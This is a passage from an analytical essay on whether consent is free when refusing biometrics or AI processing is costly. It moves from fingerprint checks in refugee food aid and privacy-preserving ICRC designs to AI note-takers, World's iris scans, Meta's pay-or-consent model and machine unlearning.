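Uganda had problems of both kinds. In February 2018, people running refugee operations were accused of inflating the number of refugees, skimming aid, and trafficking women and girls. UNHCR and the Office of the Prime Minister then spent $11 million on a nationwide biometric count, according to ISS Africa's *How Uganda and UNHCR failed refugees*. They counted 1.15 million refugees, at nearly $10 each. UNHCR and the Ugandan government said the results would make aid "more focused and targeted". A biometric count is a good way to correct an inflated total, but it could not have revealed the contracting problems that UN auditors found. UNHCR had given contracts to questionable companies on the government's recommendation.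 It had also paid $320,000 for an empty parking lot, more than twice its stated value, and nobody could produce a title to it.

UNHCR has sometimes answered an allegation with evidence about a different problem. When refugees and former employees told NBC that staff in several countries had taken bribes, a UNHCR spokesperson replied that biometric registration "makes theft of identity virtually impossible", but scanning fingerprints doesn't stop an official from asking for money. Biometric Update's *Fraud accusations at UN refugee agency highlight importance of biometric systems* reports that refugees NBC interviewed agreed that the agency used biometrics.

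### What agencies say they have saved

In October 2013 WFP and UNHCR agreed to check the fingerprints of everyone collecting food in Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma refugee camps. If someone's prints didn't match, staff could look at their photograph or interview them briefly. Staff withheld food only if they still couldn't establish who the person was. WFP says the system helped reduce fraud and saved $1.5 million a month.

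That would be $18 million a year, enough to matter to an agency that keeps having to cut rations. WFP says it previously had no effective way to limit food to refugees who lived in the camps, so it is plausible that many people were collecting with cards that belonged to someone else. But the savings would also include any food that entitled people could no longer collect, such as the ration of a sick woman who used to send a neighbour for it. To separate these losses from fraud, someone would have to visit people who stopped collecting and find out why.

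Someone in the sector told Holloway and colleagues that biometrics had cut fraud by 20% of the value distributed. The studies behind this figure were not public, so the researchers couldn't assess it. An agency that cites such savings to justify compulsory fingerprinting should publish how it calculated them.

Auditors can also confirm that a control exists without showing how much it saves. UNHCR spent $448 million helping almost 1.5 million people in Ukraine between March and December 2022. The Geneva Observer's *Buying and Spending in a Country at War* reports that auditors found measures to prevent and detect duplicate payments. To judge how much those measures saved, donors would also need to know how many duplicates they caught.

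### The ration trial in Jharkhand

India has much better evidence, because researchers could compare areas with and without biometric checks. In the state of Jharkhand, poor households buy heavily subsidised grain from local ration shops. The government sends the grain to shop dealers, some of whom sell part of it elsewhere for a higher price. The difference between what the government sends and what households receive is called leakage.

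*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a trial, run with the state government, that randomised which areas introduced biometric checks first. The trial covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million recipients. In the treatment areas, a member of each household had to put a finger on a reader, which checked the print against the Aadhaar database. The researchers surveyed households about the grain they received and compared their answers with official records of what the government had sent.

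The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage, and they made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the trial lost about 10% of their benefits. The checks probably failed to reduce leakage because dealers didn't need false customers to steal grain. They could give real customers less than they were due, and a fingerprint reader doesn't measure how much grain is handed over.

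The state later used the electronic records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent that much less. The evidence on this change comes from a natural experiment rather than a randomised one, so it is less secure. Leakage fell substantially, but eligible households also received less. A dealer who had already stolen and sold the missing grain now had too little for his customers, so some of them went without. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

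*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economist Jean Drèze and several colleagues, argues that the researchers' public summaries made these reforms sound too successful. It describes the reforms as "pain without gain" and says the short-lived attempt to reconcile stocks did little to change that. The description fits the fingerprint checks, which hurt some people and did not reduce theft. The later fall in leakage was a real gain, but it came from comparing stocks with sales. A state could make the same comparison using sales recorded with an ordinary smart card, as long as dealers couldn't fake the records.

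An earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh went much better. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) reports on a randomised rollout of biometric smartcards for paying pensions and public employment wages across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people. The cards made wage payments faster, more predictable and less corrupt, without reducing access to the programme. Few people lost out, perhaps partly because the government hadn't fully implemented the system and people without a working card could still get paid in other ways. In their review of both studies, the three researchers put building in safeguards first among five policy suggestions.

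Neither trial involved refugees, and the results might not apply to them. If most of the diversion in a camp comes from people registering twice, a biometric search could save much more than the checks in Jharkhand did. But a camp household that loses its ration usually has fewer ways to replace it, so an agency there should worry more about excluding people by mistake.

### How matching errors add up

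Biometric systems make two kinds of error. In a false match, the software identifies two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone whose prints are on file. Stricter matching reduces false matches but produces more false non-matches. The Engine Room and Oxfam found no statistics on how often either error occurs in aid systems, so the rates below are only illustrative.

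Even if two different people's prints match by mistake only once in every 100 million comparisons, a large database can produce many false matches. Comparing everyone in a database of *n* people with everyone else takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons.

| People in the database | Comparisons | Expected false pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 5,000 |

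A database with ten times as many people has about a hundred times as many false pairs. Someone who has never registered would have about a 1% chance of falsely matching a person in a database of a million.

How much staff should trust a match also depends on how common double registration is. If 1,000 people in the large database had registered twice, and the software found them all, staff would see 6,000 matching pairs, and five out of six would be false. If 50,000 people had registered twice, fewer than one in ten would be false. An agency that believes double registration is rare should be especially reluctant to cut off someone's food because of a match alone. Staff need to compare photographs and family details, and talk to the person, before they decide.

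An agency can reduce these errors by collecting more kinds of biometrics, such as iris scans as well as fingerprints. But it then holds more data that someone could steal or misuse.

At food collection, false non-matches are the main danger. If a person has a 1% chance of failing the check each month, and each failure is independent, her chance of getting through a year without a failure is 0.99¹², or 88.6%. That leaves an 11.4% chance of failing at least once. In a camp of a million people who each have to pass the check, about 114,000 would fail at least once a year.

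In practice, failures aren't independent. Manual work and age wear down fingerprints, so a scanner that fails to read a labourer's fingers in January will probably have trouble in February too. At the extreme, the same 10,000 people would fail every month and no one else would. The monthly failure rate would still be 1%, and far fewer people would ever fail, but those 10,000 might never receive food aid. Agencies should therefore report how many people fail repeatedly, as well as the average rate.

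What happens after a fingerprint scan fails matters more than how often scans fail. With the fallback WFP describes in Kenya, someone whose fingers don't scan might lose ten minutes to an interview, but Haroun, the mechanic in Dadaab, lost a month's food money. Letting any family member collect the aid also helps, though it doesn't help people who live alone.

### Paper, codes and cards

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says most of its aid distributions still use paper. Staff may find a person's name on a list and ask her to sign for her food, or they may punch a hole in her voucher. Lists become slow to search once they have more than a few hundred names, and anyone who steals one can identify everyone on it. Vouchers don't require a central list at the distribution point, but people can forge them or use someone else's.

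Adding a secret code to a plastic card would make the card harder to borrow, without recording anything about a person's body. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) uses iris scans in refugee camps as an example, and suggests that a simpler method such as a code might work well enough with less risk. This was the expert judgement of Google researchers, who did not test it in a camp. A family could still sell the card together with its code, which a fingerprint check would prevent.

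An agency that needs to prevent this can put a fingerprint template on the card. A template is a numerical summary of the features that the software compares. When a woman collects food, a scanner compares her finger with the template on her card, so nobody has to search a central database. Staff learn only that she is the cardholder. The ICRC's biometrics policy requires this arrangement wherever possible and treats a central database held by the organisation or its contractors as highly risky.

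A biometric template on a card can't reveal that someone has registered twice. A man who wants a second ration can leave his first card at home when he registers again. The template also can't stop a household from collecting one ration with the mother's card and another with the father's, unless the cards show that they belong to the same household.

### A card that conceals who is collecting

*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at two European institutes and the ICRC, describes a way to do this without telling the distributor who the family is. Registration staff still learn the family's names, address and circumstances, because they have to decide whether it qualifies. They then give the family a smart card that records its entitlement, such as five bags of rice a month. The card also generates a random number, called the household secret. If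 another member of the family needs a card, staff copy the secret onto it.

When someone collects food, the distributor's device gives the card the current month and a list of cancelled cards. The card checks that the family isn't on the list and that it hasn't already answered for that month. It then calculates a tag:

τ = PRF*ₖ*(ε)

Here *k* is the household secret, ε is the month, and PRF is a pseudorandom function. The function always gives the same result for the same secret and month, but the result looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret. If the father collects food in March and the mother tries again a week later, her card produces the same tag, and the distributor refuses her request. In April both cards produce a new tag, which the distributor can't connect with the one from March.

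The distributor sees how much food the family is due, so an unusually large household might still stand out, and staff can recognise faces. But a militia that seized the distributor's records would find tags and quantities instead of names and the dates each person collected food.

The card also helps to catch dishonest distributors. For each collection it signs a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the number of bags. Mathematically, the commitment to a quantity *m* is *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public values and *r* is a random number that hides *m*. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to their sum. If one family is due five bags and another three, then:

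*g*⁵*h*ʳ¹ × *g*³*h*ʳ² = *g*⁸*h*ʳ¹⁺ʳ²

The distributor can prove to an auditor that these families were due eight bags in total without revealing either family's share. If ten bags have left the warehouse, the distributor has to explain the other two. There may be an innocent reason, such as a split bag or food that staff gave out in an emergency.

This addresses the kind of theft that was common in Jharkhand better than fingerprint checks do, but it proves only what the distributor was authorised to hand over, not what the family took home. A dishonest worker could let the card sign for five bags and hand over four. The design also depends on honest registration staff, since a corrupt official could issue cards to families that don't qualify. Nothing prevents legitimate recipients from giving or selling food to each other after they collect it.

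Wang and colleagues proved the privacy and security properties mathematically and built versions for smart cards and smartphones. Their tests indicated that both could work at the scale the ICRC needs, usually thousands of recipients but occasionally more than 300,000 households a year. The cards don't need an internet connection. The researchers didn't test how easily recipients could use them, which matters a lot where many people have little experience with digital devices. If a card may contain biometrics, staff should tell the person who carries it.

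### Finding duplicates without a readable database

Wang and colleagues assumed that nobody could register twice. In *Janus*, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) set out to provide a check for this. They also worked with the ICRC, whose policy generally calls for biometrics to stay on a device that the recipient holds. But a search for duplicates doesn't work if recipients can leave their data at home, so *Janus* lets the organisation hold the data in a form that nobody can read.

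Janus divides the work between the registration station and a second computer that the humanitarian organisation runs elsewhere. When someone comes to register, staff scan their fingers, irises or face. The two computers jointly compare the scan with earlier records and output only whether the person is already in the database. If staff decide to register the person, the computers add the data in protected form. The station then deletes the original scan.

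EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions. One splits each number in a template into two random-looking parts. To hide 37, for example, the station might keep 812 and the other computer 225. The parts add up to 1,037, and dropping the thousands gives 37. Neither part reveals anything alone. Another encrypts the templates in a way that lets the computers compare them without decrypting them. The last does the comparison inside a sealed area of a processor, which even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

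A thief who copied the data from one of the two computers would learn nothing about anyone's fingerprints. If an armed group captured the registration station, the organisation could shut off the other computer remotely, so the group couldn't scan people to find out who was in the programme. The two computers can also refresh their protected data, so a thief can't combine data stolen from one last year with data stolen from the other today.

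The researchers concluded that all three versions met the ICRC's needs for privacy, accuracy and speed. Their evaluation didn't use real biometric data, so it doesn't show how well staff could scan worn fingers in a crowded, dusty registration centre. They designed the system for programmes of about 10,000 people. A typical ICRC programme has between 1,000 and 10,000 recipients, and a few have as many as 100,000. The Rohingya camps have well over a million. Using the system there would require more computing power and better network connections, and would produce many more false matches.

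Janus's privacy protections also make those false matches harder to resolve. In an ordinary database, staff can look up the matching record and see that it belongs to a woman 40 years older than the applicant. Janus shows only that there is a match. Nobody can see which record caused it, so an innocent newcomer can't point out the mistake. Janus doesn't force staff to turn her away, and the organisation could still register her after talking to people who know her. Without some procedure like this, a false match could leave her without food.

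Janus also does not decide who is eligible. If Mizanur Rahman's father had registered him in such a system for relief in 2017, it would have accepted him, as UNHCR's did. If the government could later submit his fingerprints to the system, a reply that they were already in the database would be enough to hold up his passport.

The protection therefore depends on the organisation refusing to answer such queries. The researchers assume that the people running the two computers don't collude and that the humanitarian organisation controls one of them. A government could defeat the system by running both computers or by persuading the organisation to cooperate. Janus would help an agency that wanted to protect its data from the host government, but it would do little for refugees in Bangladesh if UNHCR agreed to share access.

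### A route without biometrics

Better technology reduces the harm that giving fingerprints can cause, but people still can't refuse freely unless they can get the same food another way. An agency could let each family choose between a fingerprint check and a card with a code and a photograph. Both options would have to provide the same ration and the same access to clinics and documents. If choosing the card meant walking to another camp or waiting until everyone else had eaten, few people would consider it a real option.

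Agencies already need another way to check people whose fingers don't scan. If a photograph or a short interview is good enough for a labourer with worn fingertips, it seems good enough for a neighbour who objects to the scan. An agency could reasonably reply that worn fingertips are mostly bad luck, whereas anyone planning to cheat would choose the weaker check. Someone could register once with fingerprints and again without them, and no biometric search would find the second record.

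Other checks can catch some of these people. Staff can compare names, birthplaces and family details, ask community leaders who lives where, or visit a random sample of homes. These checks all take time, and many refugees have no identity papers to confirm their details. Community leaders usually know who needs help but may not remember who registered two years ago, and some take bribes. Home visits can be intrusive, and a woman who doesn't want her fingerprints on file may also object to an official coming to count her children.

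The UN agency for Palestinian refugees, UNRWA, had trouble keeping its lists accurate because people had no incentive to report deaths or departures. According to Biometric Update's *You cannot trust a vendor*, it tried sending out large numbers of staff to update the lists. It later abandoned biometrics in favour of eKYC, an electronic identity check of the kind that banks use. eKYC can still involve biometrics, since many such checks compare a selfie with the photograph on a document. An agency that offers eKYC as an alternative should say whether it includes a face scan.

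The refusals in Nayapara give a rough idea of what an equal route might cost. Suppose 2,000 people had kept their $12 rations without giving biometrics, and every one of them had collected a second ration as well. The agency would have lost $24,000 a month, or $1,200 if one in twenty had cheated. Rations for all 1.2 million refugees in Bangladesh at the same rate would cost about $14 million a month, so even the larger loss, which assumes far more cheating than is likely, would be less than 0.2% of the total.

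More people might choose the card if it were openly available. If 120,000 did, and one in twenty of them collected twice, the loss would be $72,000 a month, or about 0.5% of the food budget. If one in five collected twice, it would be $288,000, or 2%. The agency would also have to pay for cards and extra staff. If these costs grew large enough to reduce everyone else's rations, the agency would have a good reason to tighten the checks. But it could start by offering the choice, visiting a random sample of households on each route, and publishing how much double claiming it found.

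In Bangladesh, UNHCR might be unable to offer this choice even if it cost very little, because it registers refugees jointly with a government that wants their fingerprints for checking passports and voter rolls. But then the requirement would serve the government's checks, and UNHCR couldn't defend it as necessary for distributing food.

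## AI services that people cannot practically decline

Families in the camps must pass a fingerprint check to get food. Elsewhere, organisations are putting AI systems between patients and their doctors, or between asylum-seekers and the officials who decide their claims. A patient may need the doctor but not the software that listens to the appointment and drafts the notes. If she objects, the doctor can usually type the notes himself. But if the clinic has shortened its appointments because the software saves time, she may spend half of hers watching him type, which leaves less time for the consultation than other patients get.

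### Three permissions for AI

The clinic's software can involve three permissions: for an AI system to process what the patient says, for the clinic or the software company to keep the recording, and for the company to use it to train later versions of its model. She could reasonably accept the processing and refuse the rest.

Refusing to let an AI system process personal data is often hardest, because the organisation may have reorganised its work around the system. Refusing storage is easier. A clinic has to keep a patient's medical notes, but it rarely needs the recording of the appointment once the doctor has checked the notes. A patient who refuses to let her data be used for training should lose nothing, since the model that writes up her appointment already exists. If everyone refused, the company's product would improve more slowly. The company therefore has a reason to persuade patients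 to agree, and perhaps to pay them, but it should not give worse notes to a patient who refuses.

Companies sometimes combine separate permissions into a single choice. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked its consumer users whether it could train models on their chats. It would keep the chats for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they didn't. People who refused could go on using Claude as before. But the switch was already set to "yes", and people who agreed to training could not keep the 30-day storage period.

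A promise to delete data can also fail for reasons outside the company's control. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order affected most ChatGPT users, and the duty to keep new chats ended in September.

### Clinics, meetings and schools

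In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, over its use of an AI note-taker. He alleges that nobody told him about the recording, yet his medical notes stated that he had agreed to it. If he is right, the statement is no better evidence of consent than the "yes" that one Rohingya man found on his receipt. A consent record doesn't show that anyone asked if software or a template can fill it in automatically.

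Whether patients agree also depends on how much they are told. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025) reports a small pilot in which about 82% of patients were willing to have an AI note-taker after a basic explanation. When they learned more about the AI, the storage of their data and the companies involved, only about 55% were willing. A clinic that wants most patients to agree therefore has a reason to keep the explanation short.

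At work, people who object to an AI note-taker often find that someone else has turned it on. Otter.ai sells software that joins online meetings and transcribes them. In August 2025, a man without an Otter account sued the company in California, alleging that it had recorded a meeting he attended and used such recordings to train its speech recognition. Even a host who agrees to both can't consent for the guests. A junior employee can ask her manager to remove the note-taker from his meeting, but she may keep quiet to protect her next pay review.

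Schools can make refusal even harder. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, used a program called Gaggle to scan pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence, and current and former students sued. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the program had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that officials judged nearly two-thirds of them to be non-issues. A pupil can avoid the scans only by not using the account she needs for her homework. The district has a serious reason not to offer an opt-out, because a suicidal teenager might take it. That is an argument for scanning without consent, and to rely on it the district would have to show that the program finds enough children in danger to justify reading everyone's files.

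Courts may accept a user's agreement as sufficient without asking how easily the user could have refused. In September 2026 a US judge dismissed a Californian's claim over his voiceprint because he had authorised Meta to use his voice data, according to *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026). A separate case under Illinois's biometric privacy law is continuing. Authorisation may settle a legal claim like this one, but it doesn't show that the man could have used the same service without handing over his voice data.

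### Asylum offices and aid agencies

An asylum-seeker can't take her claim to a different government department. In 2025 Britain's Home Office published an evaluation of an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers. The tool saved them an average of 23 minutes a case. About 9% of its summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot. The evaluation concentrated on caseworkers' time and opinions, so it couldn't show whether applicants understood that software had summarised their accounts of persecution, or how many would have refused its use.

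Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in 2023, holding that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But the protection does little for someone whose caseworker reads an AI summary of her case and then makes the decision himself. If the summary omits a police visit to her home, he may not know to ask about it.

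Aid agencies also use models to decide who gets help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly selected people for cash payments partly by analysing mobile phone records. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) found that this approach missed 4% to 21% fewer eligible people than the available geographic methods. A full register of households' circumstances would have missed even fewer, but Togo didn't have one.

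A model that chooses aid recipients from their phone records can be good for poor people as a group and still leave an individual no practical way to refuse, because a woman who keeps her records private won't be chosen. An agency could let her apply in person, which would also help people without phones.

Agencies can become dependent on their suppliers too. In *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, Kimery (2026) reports that a UN audit raised privacy concerns about WFP's work with Palantir, a US data analysis company. In August 2026, WFP was preparing to renew the deal but had not settled how it could leave. Even a WFP official who agreed with a refugee's objection to a contractor's system might have no other system to use.

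### World's payments for iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives them a digital credential, called a World ID, to prove online that they are human and not an AI program. Tools for Humanity, which develops the project, has also given them cryptocurrency. Nobody was entitled to these tokens, so on Wertheimer's account this was an offer, like rice for an iris scan in a camp where everyone already has a ration. Courts and regulators have been much less willing to accept the consent people gave.

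The fullest ruling on payment is the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, and four other organisations challenged World's iris scans, saying people received tokens worth about $50 for them. World's companies replied that participation was voluntary and informed, and that they had submitted an impact assessment. Justice Roselyne Aburili let the five organisations sue even though none had given World an iris scan, because only people whose data were at stake could use the regulator's complaints procedure. This matters for poor people, few of whom could bring such a case themselves.

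She ruled on 5 May 2025 that the consent was not free, specific or informed. People running the Orbs had often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. World had not adequately explained the risks, and it had treated one agreement as covering many uses of the data. She also found that World had not carried out a proper impact assessment and had continued processing data after Kenya's regulator told it in 2022 to restrict this.

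Her argument that the tokens made consent unfree, because vulnerable people might find them "an irresistible incentive", is less convincing. Many people take jobs because they can't afford to turn down the wages, and their consent to work is usually valid. Emanuel argues that payment is harmless when someone independent has checked the risks, but this would not have helped World, because nobody had done so adequately. The operators who accepted the terms are a simpler problem, because a competent adult hasn't agreed to terms that a stranger accepted on his phone.

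The judge gave the companies seven days to destroy the Kenyan data under the regulator's supervision. She also barred them from collecting more without an adequate impact assessment or by using cryptocurrency to induce consent. The Katiba Institute later welcomed the deletion and praised the regulator for ensuring full compliance. By contrast, more than a year after the Garissa ruling on the refugee database, the government had not fully carried it out.

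In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority ordered World to stop paying Brazilians for iris scans, although it did not ban the scans themselves. World then moved the reward into a separate app that users had to install, and planned to release the tokens gradually as people used the service. Miola (2025), one of the authority's directors, rejected this in his vote, *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, because people would still be paid for their scans, only through more steps.

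World next proposed to give people nothing for their own scans. After 24 hours, they could invite friends and would receive tokens if those friends had their eyes scanned too. The authority's technical staff thought this removed the direct link between payment and scanning that might invalidate consent. Sabbat (2025), in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, disagreed because World would still pay only when someone gave up new biometric data. He also noted that World had concentrated its scanning sites in areas with many people on low incomes, and that publicity had presented the scans as a way to make money. The authority's board upheld the ban on 6 August 2025.

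The staff had a point, since a person who gets no tokens for her scan has less reason to ignore the risks than one who needs $50 that day. But she might still agree so that she can earn rewards for recruiting friends, and each friend would hear about the scheme from someone who profits if he signs up. The authority had issued only preliminary decisions, with no final ruling on whether the consent was valid.

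World also tried to change its legal ground in Brazil from consent to fraud prevention, and Miola refused this as well. The change would have taken away people's ability to withdraw their consent while its validity was under investigation. An organisation should choose its legal ground before it collects the data, and a regulator's objection to the first choice isn't a good reason to switch.

In Europe the dispute was mainly about whether people could leave World's system after joining. Like UNHCR, World searches its stored scans for duplicates. The Bavaria Data Protection Authority for the Private Sector (2025) ordered World to get explicit consent for this and to let people erase their data. It also ordered World to delete the iris codes (numerical summaries of the scans) it had collected under its European operation up to 13 December 2024. World said it had already erased the original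 codes and replaced them with split versions that it could not recombine, but the regulator ordered it to delete those too.

World had argued that the scheme was voluntary, and that erasing data would defeat its purpose. The second argument has some force, since erasure would let people register twice, as it would in a food programme. But it undermines the first, because World wanted to stop people who had chosen to join from fully leaving. A decision made in a shopping centre could then bind someone for decades. The regulator assumed that an 18-year-old's iris data would need protection for about 80 years.

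Spain's regulator suspended World's data collection in March 2024. It objected, among other things, that World had collected minors' data and didn't let users withdraw consent. Letslaw reports that the National Court upheld the suspension. In October 2025 the Philippine regulator ordered Tools for Humanity to stop processing data in the country. GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that the regulator considered the payments undue influence and the iris scans "excessive and not necessary" for proving that someone is human. The company planned to ask for reconsideration and told the Daily Tribune (2025) that the order could deny millions of Filipinos protection from scams and AI-driven fraud.

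Most people can still ignore World without much trouble, but this could change. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). By October it was offering its checks to banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Being shut out of a dating app is a minor loss, but someone whose bank accepted no other proof that she is human could lose access to her wages. Regulators that want people to remain free to refuse should therefore require such services to accept another form of proof before the iris scan becomes standard.

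### What Meta may charge for a refusal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to rely on its contract with users to justify targeting advertisements at them with data from other websites and apps. Germany's competition authority objected in 2019, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as Case C-252/21, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*.

The court held on 4 July 2023 that people can use a social network without personalised advertising, so the contract didn't justify using their data for it. Meta also couldn't rely on its interest in funding the service to use the data without consent. Users could still give valid consent despite Meta's market dominance, but that dominance was an important factor, and Meta had to prove that they agreed freely. They had to be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the whole network. The court added that Meta should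 offer those who refused an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

In November 2023 Meta began requiring European users to either accept tracking or pay at least €9.99 a month for a version without advertisements. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for very large platforms, had already set a stricter requirement, which began to bind Meta in March 2024. That July, the European Commission objected in its preliminary findings that Meta did not offer an equivalent but less personalised version of its networks, according to Fortune (2024). The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the fine covered only the months when users had to choose between paying and full tracking.

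| Choice offered from | What someone who refused full tracking could do | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Pay for a version without advertisements, or leave | Breached the DMA from March to November 2024 |
| November 2024 | Also use a free version with less personalised advertisements | Assessed it separately and said a breach might be continuing |
| January 2026 | Choose to share less data and see less personalised advertisements | Accepted Meta's undertaking to offer the choice |

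The design of the screens mattered as well as the options. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that in the November 2024 version Meta put the less personalised option late in the process and described it in unclear, non-neutral language. The European Commission (2025) described the 2026 choice as the first of its kind on Meta's networks, and Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission planned to gather evidence about how people used it. In March 2026, BEUC was still assessing whether Meta's changes complied with EU law. The share of users who choose the less personalised option could indicate whether the new screens work. If very few do, even though most people told surveys that they disliked tracking, the Commission should suspect the design before concluding that people have changed their minds.

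Whether a fee for refusing data collection makes the choice unfree depends on what people are already entitled to. If nobody has a right to a free social network, Meta may ask for money or data, just as a cinema may offer cheaper seats to people who watch the advertisements. The EU's Digital Markets Act changes this by entitling users to a less personalised alternative. Charging for that alternative can then be coercive, like the host of a government-funded kitchen asking for a bottle of wine in return for a meal that guests are already owed.

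In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for being willing to ignore the economic harm it causes companies. That harm is relevant to whether the rule is wise, because if less personalised advertisements earn much less, Meta might spend less on the service or eventually charge everyone, including people who never minded tracking. But the profitability of tracking is not evidence that users agreed to it freely.

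### Posts as training data

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI on European adults' public posts and comments, and on their conversations with its AI assistant. It relied on its legitimate interest as the legal basis instead of asking for consent, and it gave people a form to object. They could fill it in and keep using Facebook and Instagram, so refusing took a few minutes for those who knew about the form.

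A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had no less intrusive way to pursue its aim that would be equally effective, and gave weight to the posts being public and to users' ability to object. It also found no breach of the DMA. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court assessed the law only provisionally.

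Nobody lost the service by opting out, which mattered most to refugees. But Meta treated silence as permission. Opting out also couldn't fully protect someone, since her friends might mention her in their own public posts. She had good reason to object before 27 May, because Meta could leave her posts out of the training data much more easily than it could remove them from a trained model.

### Why training is hard to undo

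A database keeps each person's record in an identifiable place. A trained model has no such place. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In a simple version of the procedure, each adjustment is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; xₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the parameters before the adjustment, xₜ is a piece of training data, L measures the model's error on it, ∇L shows how that error changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a woman's post was the tenth piece of data. Reversing the tenth step wouldn't remove her influence, because every later step started from parameters that her post had changed.

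The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her post, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Machine unlearning refers to methods that try to get the same result more cheaply. Ideally, nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that was never trained on the post.

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate groups and training a smaller model on each. If someone objects, the company retrains only the model trained on her data. This works best if the company plans for it from the start, and the divided system may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

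Other methods adjust an existing model. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on language models with seven billion parameters. Most reduced the models' ability to repeat the removed text or answer questions about it. But only one avoided serious leaks about whether the text had been in the training data, and the methods often made the models worse overall. They also worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as objections would at a company with millions of users.

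A model can also still contain information it appears to have forgotten. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models that had been made to forget specific information and stored them at lower numerical precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at the lower precision.

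This makes it hard for anyone outside the company to check. If a chatbot doesn't repeat a woman's post, the model may no longer retain it, or she may have asked the wrong question. Even inspecting the model's parameters might not reveal whether the post was used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with and without a particular piece of data can produce the same parameters, and concluded that auditors have to examine the procedure a company followed. A company that wants people to trust its promise should therefore keep records of what it trained on and let an independent auditor inspect them.

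One person's post usually has little effect on a large model, and someone who wrote about the same football match as a million others faces little risk. The risk is greater for unusual details, such as a rare illness in a small village, which a model may memorise and repeat. For such details, asking for consent before training is much safer than offering removal afterwards.

### How close the comparison with refugees is

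A family in Nayapara that refused biometrics lost its food, and Bangladesh doesn't let refugees leave the camps to look for another source of rations. Someone who leaves Instagram loses photographs, contacts and perhaps some entertainment, but most users can switch to another app or telephone their friends. Saying that the family and the Instagram user both simply lacked a choice would trivialise the family's position.

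The same service can be optional for one person and close to essential for another. A teenager may use Facebook out of habit, while a woman who sells cakes through it could lose most of her customers by leaving. A job applicant may be able to avoid one employer's AI interview by applying elsewhere, but not if every large employer in her town uses the same system. An asylum-seeker is in much the same position as a refugee at a registration desk, because a single authority controls something she urgently needs.

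Companies also lack UNHCR's immunity, so the Commission could fine Meta, and a Kenyan judge could order World to destroy its data. But a company may be unable to remove a user's posts from its model, whereas UNHCR can find and delete a refugee's record. Refugee records are usually more dangerous, because a hostile government can find people much more easily with a list of names than with a model trained on millions of posts.

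### Opting out and asking for a human

There is a good case for using AI by default and letting people opt out. If an AI note-taker gives doctors more time to listen, requiring every patient to sign a form first might delay an improvement that most would welcome. Training data are also more representative when most people stay in. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reported that five leading speech recognition systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A system trained mainly on eager volunteers may work badly for everyone else, including the patients who most need an accurate record.

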